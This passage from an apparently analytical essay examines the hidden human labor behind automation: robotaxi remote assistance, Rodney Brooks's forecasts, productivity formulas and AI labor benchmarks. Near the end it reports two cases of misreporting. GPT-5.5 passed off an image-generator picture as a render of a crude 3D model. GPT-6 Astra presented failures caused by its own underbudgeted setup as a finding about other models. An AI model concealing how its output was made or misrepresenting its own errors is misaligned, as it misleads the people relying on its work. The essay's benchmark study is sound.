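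People also exaggerate what the helpers do. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarizing Brooks, wrote that all the US robotaxi services had remote operators "monitoring their robotaxis and intervening as needed". Waymo's agents usually wait for a request, and they don't monitor particular cars. Readers of the viral Just Walk Out story made a similar mistake when they pictured staff watching shoppers live.

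Even an expert can't easily tell whether a car's software or a remote human decided what it did. Brooks describes an empty Waymo car coming down the steep street outside his house in November 2025, while a delivery truck was unloading a pallet that stuck out past the truck's side. The car tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks walked toward it to make it back off. It then sat still for a while, turned around in two stages and left. Brooks inferred that a remote agent had told it where to go.

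Brooks may well be right, but he saw only a pause and a turn, which the software could also have produced. Once people know that helpers exist, they can credit the helpers with every sensible thing a car does and blame the software for the rest. Only Waymo's log of the session could show whether a helper deserves the credit here.

### The robotaxi forecasts

In 2019, Musk planned to turn cars that customers already owned into robotaxis through a software update. Other companies set dates for purpose-built fleets and missed them as well.

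| Forecast | Made in | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: over a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | More than 200 without safety drivers in September 2026 |
| Ford: ride-hailing cars with no steering wheel | 2016 | 2021 | Its self-driving partner, Argo AI, shut down in 2022 |
| GM: robotaxis in big cities | 2017 | 2019 | Cruise began charging fares in 2022, and GM stopped funding it in 2024 |
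| Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | 2018 | Early 2020s | About 57,000 trips a day in February 2026 |
| Brooks: no driverless taxis with free choice of stops in a major US city | 2018 | Not before 2032 | San Francisco by 2024, with remote assistance |
| Brooks: no such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2018 | Not before 2028 | Waymo in 15 cities in late 2026 |

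Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. Brooks probably chose predictions that were famous for their ambition, so the list isn't a fair sample of everything the industry expected. Still, the industry's executives were clearly far too optimistic.

Hidden labor can't explain much of that optimism. The executives employed the people who sat in their test cars, so the labor wasn't hidden from them. More likely, they saw cars handle ordinary driving well and underestimated how long it would take to handle rare situations. They also had a reason to sound optimistic because they needed to raise money.

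Musk's forecast shows how ordinary driving can mislead people about how close a car is to driving itself. If a Tesla owner had to take over once every 100 miles, the car would seem nearly finished, because most trips would need no help. But a million such cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need help a million times a day.

Hidden labor may have had more effect on outsiders, who saw demonstrations without knowing what people had contributed. The size of this effect is hard to judge because reporters and investors were also repeating what the executives told them.

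The discovery of human help clearly influenced Brooks, a prominent skeptic. In his January 2024 entry, he wrote of the driverless taxi service he had predicted for no earlier than 2032: "Looked like it was getting close until the dirty laundry came out." Cruise had just admitted that staff assisted its cars a few percent of the time. Brooks decided that this was "not driverless" and assumed the same of Waymo. A year later he noted that Waymo's service looked and felt, eight years early, like the one he had predicted, but he still didn't count it as a full success because people were in the loop.

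Brooks has a category called "hemming and hawing" for technology that seems to have arrived but depends on people the companies never disclose. The category is useful, but "never" was unfair to Waymo, which had publicly explained its remote assistance in 2024.

Brooks relaxed his definition in a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He now accepts services in which a remote person can intervene, but not those with a safety driver in the front or in a following car. He made the change while judging his 50-city prediction, where the looser definition makes it harder for him to be right. Under the same definition, his 2032 prediction was eight years too pessimistic.

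Brooks also declared the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026 and didn't think it could grow fivefold the next year. Waymo has since reached 15. If that count uses the same definition of a city, Waymo needs to grow by a factor of 3.3 in 2027 to reach 50, after tripling in 2026. He will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

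Brooks's judgment of Tesla has proved less accurate. On January 1, 2026, he thought that a Tesla taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment". Eight months later, Tesla began commercial service with these taxis in Austin, though the fleet was small.

However, Brooks hasn't been a consistent pessimist. He was too optimistic about electric cars, for reasons unrelated to hidden labor. In 2018 he said they could reach 30% of US sales as early as 2027, but their share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

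### "No one in the car", "no one helping" and "cheaper than a person"

Forecasters who agree about the technology can still be decades apart if they are predicting different milestones:

| Milestone | Where robotaxis stand |
|---|---|
| No one in the car | Waymo opened such a service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and Tesla began removing its monitors in January 2026 |
| No one helping | No large US service has reached this |
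| Cheaper than a person | Fares are still above ordinary ride-hailing in the US and China, according to the International Energy Agency |

A company may never have a good reason to stop helping its cars entirely. Suppose Waymo's agent time, about 11 seconds per mile in February 2026, halved every year. After ten years it would be about a hundredth of a second per mile, too little to matter to the company's costs, but anyone who had bet that no one would be helping the cars by then would still lose.

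The price milestone can come before or after the others. A company with cheap cars and well-paid remote staff could undercut taxi drivers while people still helped on every trip. Sensors and depots could keep a service expensive even if it needed no human help. A low fare also doesn't show that a ride is cheap to provide, since a company can charge less than its costs to win customers.

Brooks predicts that the human intervention rate will determine whether US robotaxis are profitable. That looks doubtful for remote advice, because Waymo's agents probably cost only around 6 cents a mile. Brooks also counts depot and roadside work, which makes the prediction more plausible, but the amount of that work is a poor measure of how well the car drives.

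Definitions also change while people wait for a prediction to come true. The Arizona Daily Star relays Brooks's complaint that promoters redefine terms so they can claim to have kept their promises. In 2018 a "self-driving car" generally meant one that a family could own and send anywhere, but now it usually means a taxi that operates in certain cities. The complaint is justified, but skeptics can change definitions too. Brooks writes that a car that calls for remote help is "somewhat less" than Level 4, although such a car can still meet the engineering standard for that level.

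Roy wants to call a vehicle autonomous only if it needs no human supervision. This definition prevents exaggeration, but it would put a car that needs constant watching in the same category as one that someone checks once a month. Anyone using it to track progress from the first car to the second would record no change for years.

Humanoid robots have the same problem with definitions. Brooks mentions a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030, about 13 million homes. The current plans for home robots all involve remote operators, according to Brooks. If each robot needed just half an hour of teleoperation a day, the industry would need over a million full-time operators:

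13 million robots × 0.5 hours × 7 days ÷ 40 hours = about 1.1 million operators

The forecast would therefore require either an enormous new workforce or software much better than anything now on sale.

### Why the last few percent matter so much

Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours and a machine takes over 90 of them. The person needs only 10 hours per job and can finish ten jobs in the time one used to take. In general:

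output per worker = 1 ÷ (1 − automated share of work)

Automating 90% of the work gives 10 times the output, and automating 99% gives 100 times. These figures assume that the percentages measure the hours people used to spend, not the number of tasks. They also assume that the machine's part takes no human time, that the machine keeps up with the person, that the quality stays the same, and that somebody wants the extra output.

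The assumption about human time usually fails because someone checks the machine's work. The last column below assumes this checking takes 5% of the time people once needed to do the work themselves.

| Automated share | Output per worker, no checking | Output per worker, 5% checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 17 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 20 times |

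With 5% checking, output can never rise above 20 times, however good the machine gets, unless the checking itself becomes faster.

A little hidden labor can therefore make a forecast badly wrong. Someone who believes a company has automated 99% of its work, when the true share is 90%, will expect ten times the actual output per worker. Nate's founder told an investor that automation succeeded on 93 to 97% of purchases. If those purchases had needed no human time, each worker could have supported 14 to 33 times as many orders as without automation. According to prosecutors, each worker actually supported about the same number as without it.

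An accurate percentage can mislead in the same way if it doesn't measure hours. Baemin's robots travel 99.2% of their distance without a person in control. Putting that figure into the formula gives 125 times, but each operator covers only a little more than 20 robots.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has described a future in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This would require automating 99.9% of the work with almost no human checking. If checking takes 5% as much labor as doing the work, 100 people could do the work of about 2,000. Anthropic also expects some things to stay slow, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use.

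The output of Anthropic's own engineers is a partial test of the formula. Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's production code, and each engineer was producing eight times as much code as before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Eight falls between the formula's results of 5 times at 80% and 10 times at 90%, but this may be a coincidence. The true gain in productivity is unclear, because the 80% is a share of code rather than of engineers' working hours, and engineers who can get code with little effort may accept more of it than the product needs.

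### How much one reversal should change an estimate

Firms bring people back for many reasons. In Robert Half's US survey, managers who had restored jobs cited higher demand almost as often as knowledge the AI lacked. Some reversals follow a union dispute, a new law or a change of supplier. We can use Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability after new evidence, to work out how much one reversal should change our beliefs about AI.

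Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that today's software can do a certain job well. One firm that automated the job, chosen at random, turns out to have brought people back. If the software can't do the job, assume that half of such firms reverse, because others put up with poor service. If it can, assume that 30% reverse anyway for reasons of cost, service or law. The new probability is:

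(0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.18 ÷ 0.38 = 47%

The reversal is weak evidence against the software. If firms with good software reversed only 5% of the time, the same news would lower the estimate to 13%. People who treat a reversal as proof that AI failed are in effect assuming that firms have no other reasons to reverse.

However, reporters look for reversals, and a company whose chatbot works as planned rarely makes the news, so readers don't hear about a random sample of firms. If 50 firms automate the job and each has a 5% chance of reversing when the software is good, the chance that at least one reverses is 92% (1 − 0.95^50). When the software is bad, at least one reversal is almost certain. Hearing that some firm has reversed therefore lowers the estimated probability that the software is good only from 60% to 58%.

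A count of all 50 firms would be far more useful:

| What the forecaster learns | Reversal rate assumed with good software | Chance that the software can do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 60% |
| One randomly chosen firm reversed | 30% | 47% |
| One randomly chosen firm reversed | 5% | 13% |
| At least one of 50 firms reversed | 5% | 58% |
| 15 of 50 firms reversed | 30% | 99% |
| 25 of 50 firms reversed | 30% | 2% |

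Fifteen reversals would be strong evidence in favor of the software, though 15 news stories about failed automation would probably persuade most readers of the opposite. The last two rows overstate how confident we could be in practice, because they assume that the firms are independent and that we know both reversal rates. Firms often share a supplier, so one bad product can cause many reversals.

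The reason for a reversal also affects how much it should change an estimate of the software's quality. If a bank keeps its staff because more customers are calling, the estimate should hardly change, because that is about as likely with good software as with bad. If a restaurant chain drops an ordering system because it gets orders wrong, as McDonald's apparently did with IBM's, the estimate should fall, but only for that product at that time.

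### Measures that would mislead less

Companies could publish human time per unit for the same service every few months. A trend is harder to misread than a single number because it shows whether people's share of the work is shrinking and how fast. Baemin comes closest to publishing such a trend. Its operators step in about an eighth as often per delivery as they did 22 months earlier, so the rate has halved roughly every seven months.

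The main objection to this figure is that a company can lower it by avoiding hard cases or tolerating more mistakes, as it can with an intervention rate. The figure should therefore appear next to an error rate.

Another approach is to test what software can do without human help. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional produced, and the agent passes only if its work is at least as good.

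The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. The latest published score, by Anthropic's Fable 5, is 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that Fable 5's score was 16.1% in July 2026, but the evaluators had graded only 218 projects by then, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. Newer models such as Fable 5.2 apparently have no published score yet.

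Some people treated the low initial score as a lasting measure of what AI agents can do. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* stated that AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work tasks. The best score then rose sixfold in less than a year. In November 2026, a reader commenting on an Epoch AI article still gave 2.5% as the best result, and Epoch's page on the index still described current scores as "in the low single-digit percentages".

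The index has several weaknesses:

- **Self-contained projects.** Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores wouldn't imply full automation of a profession, because the tasks are well defined. A real freelancer also has to work out what the client wants.
- **No partial credit.** An animation that a person could fix in ten minutes counts the same as a useless one, so the score can understate how much labor an agent saves.
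- **A changing setup.** The newer agents had better tools and a second agent that criticized their work. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. Some of the improvement therefore came from the setup rather than the model.
- **Expensive grading.** When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%.

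The need for human graders is related to hidden labor because in both cases a finished product can conceal how it was made. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a bathroom and produce a realistic picture from it. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to discover this.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested AI models on its own staff's tasks, giving partial credit. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee, but the work on every task would still have needed revision or been unacceptable. In one task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about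 the models.

A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, and none met Epoch's standard. But Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the original test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing tasks once AI can do them lowers the average score and hides some of the progress. A list of the removed tasks would be worth publishing next to the score.

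A company can also estimate directly how much of its work people still do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is much more informative than the share of code that Claude writes, because it measures who directs the work.

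However, that estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company has an interest in the result. Deciding what counts as "led" also requires judgment, and the percentage doesn't measure how many hours the supervision took. If supervision took no time and the 26% were a share of working hours, the formula would give only 1.35 times the output per researcher.

The figure also leaves out Claude's help with work led by people, and that help may matter more at present. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for around 80% of the speedup, mainly by assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important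 parts of model training.

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to its internal data so that they can monitor measures like the 26%. The evaluators could make that figure much more useful by recording how long people spend supervising the work that Claude leads.
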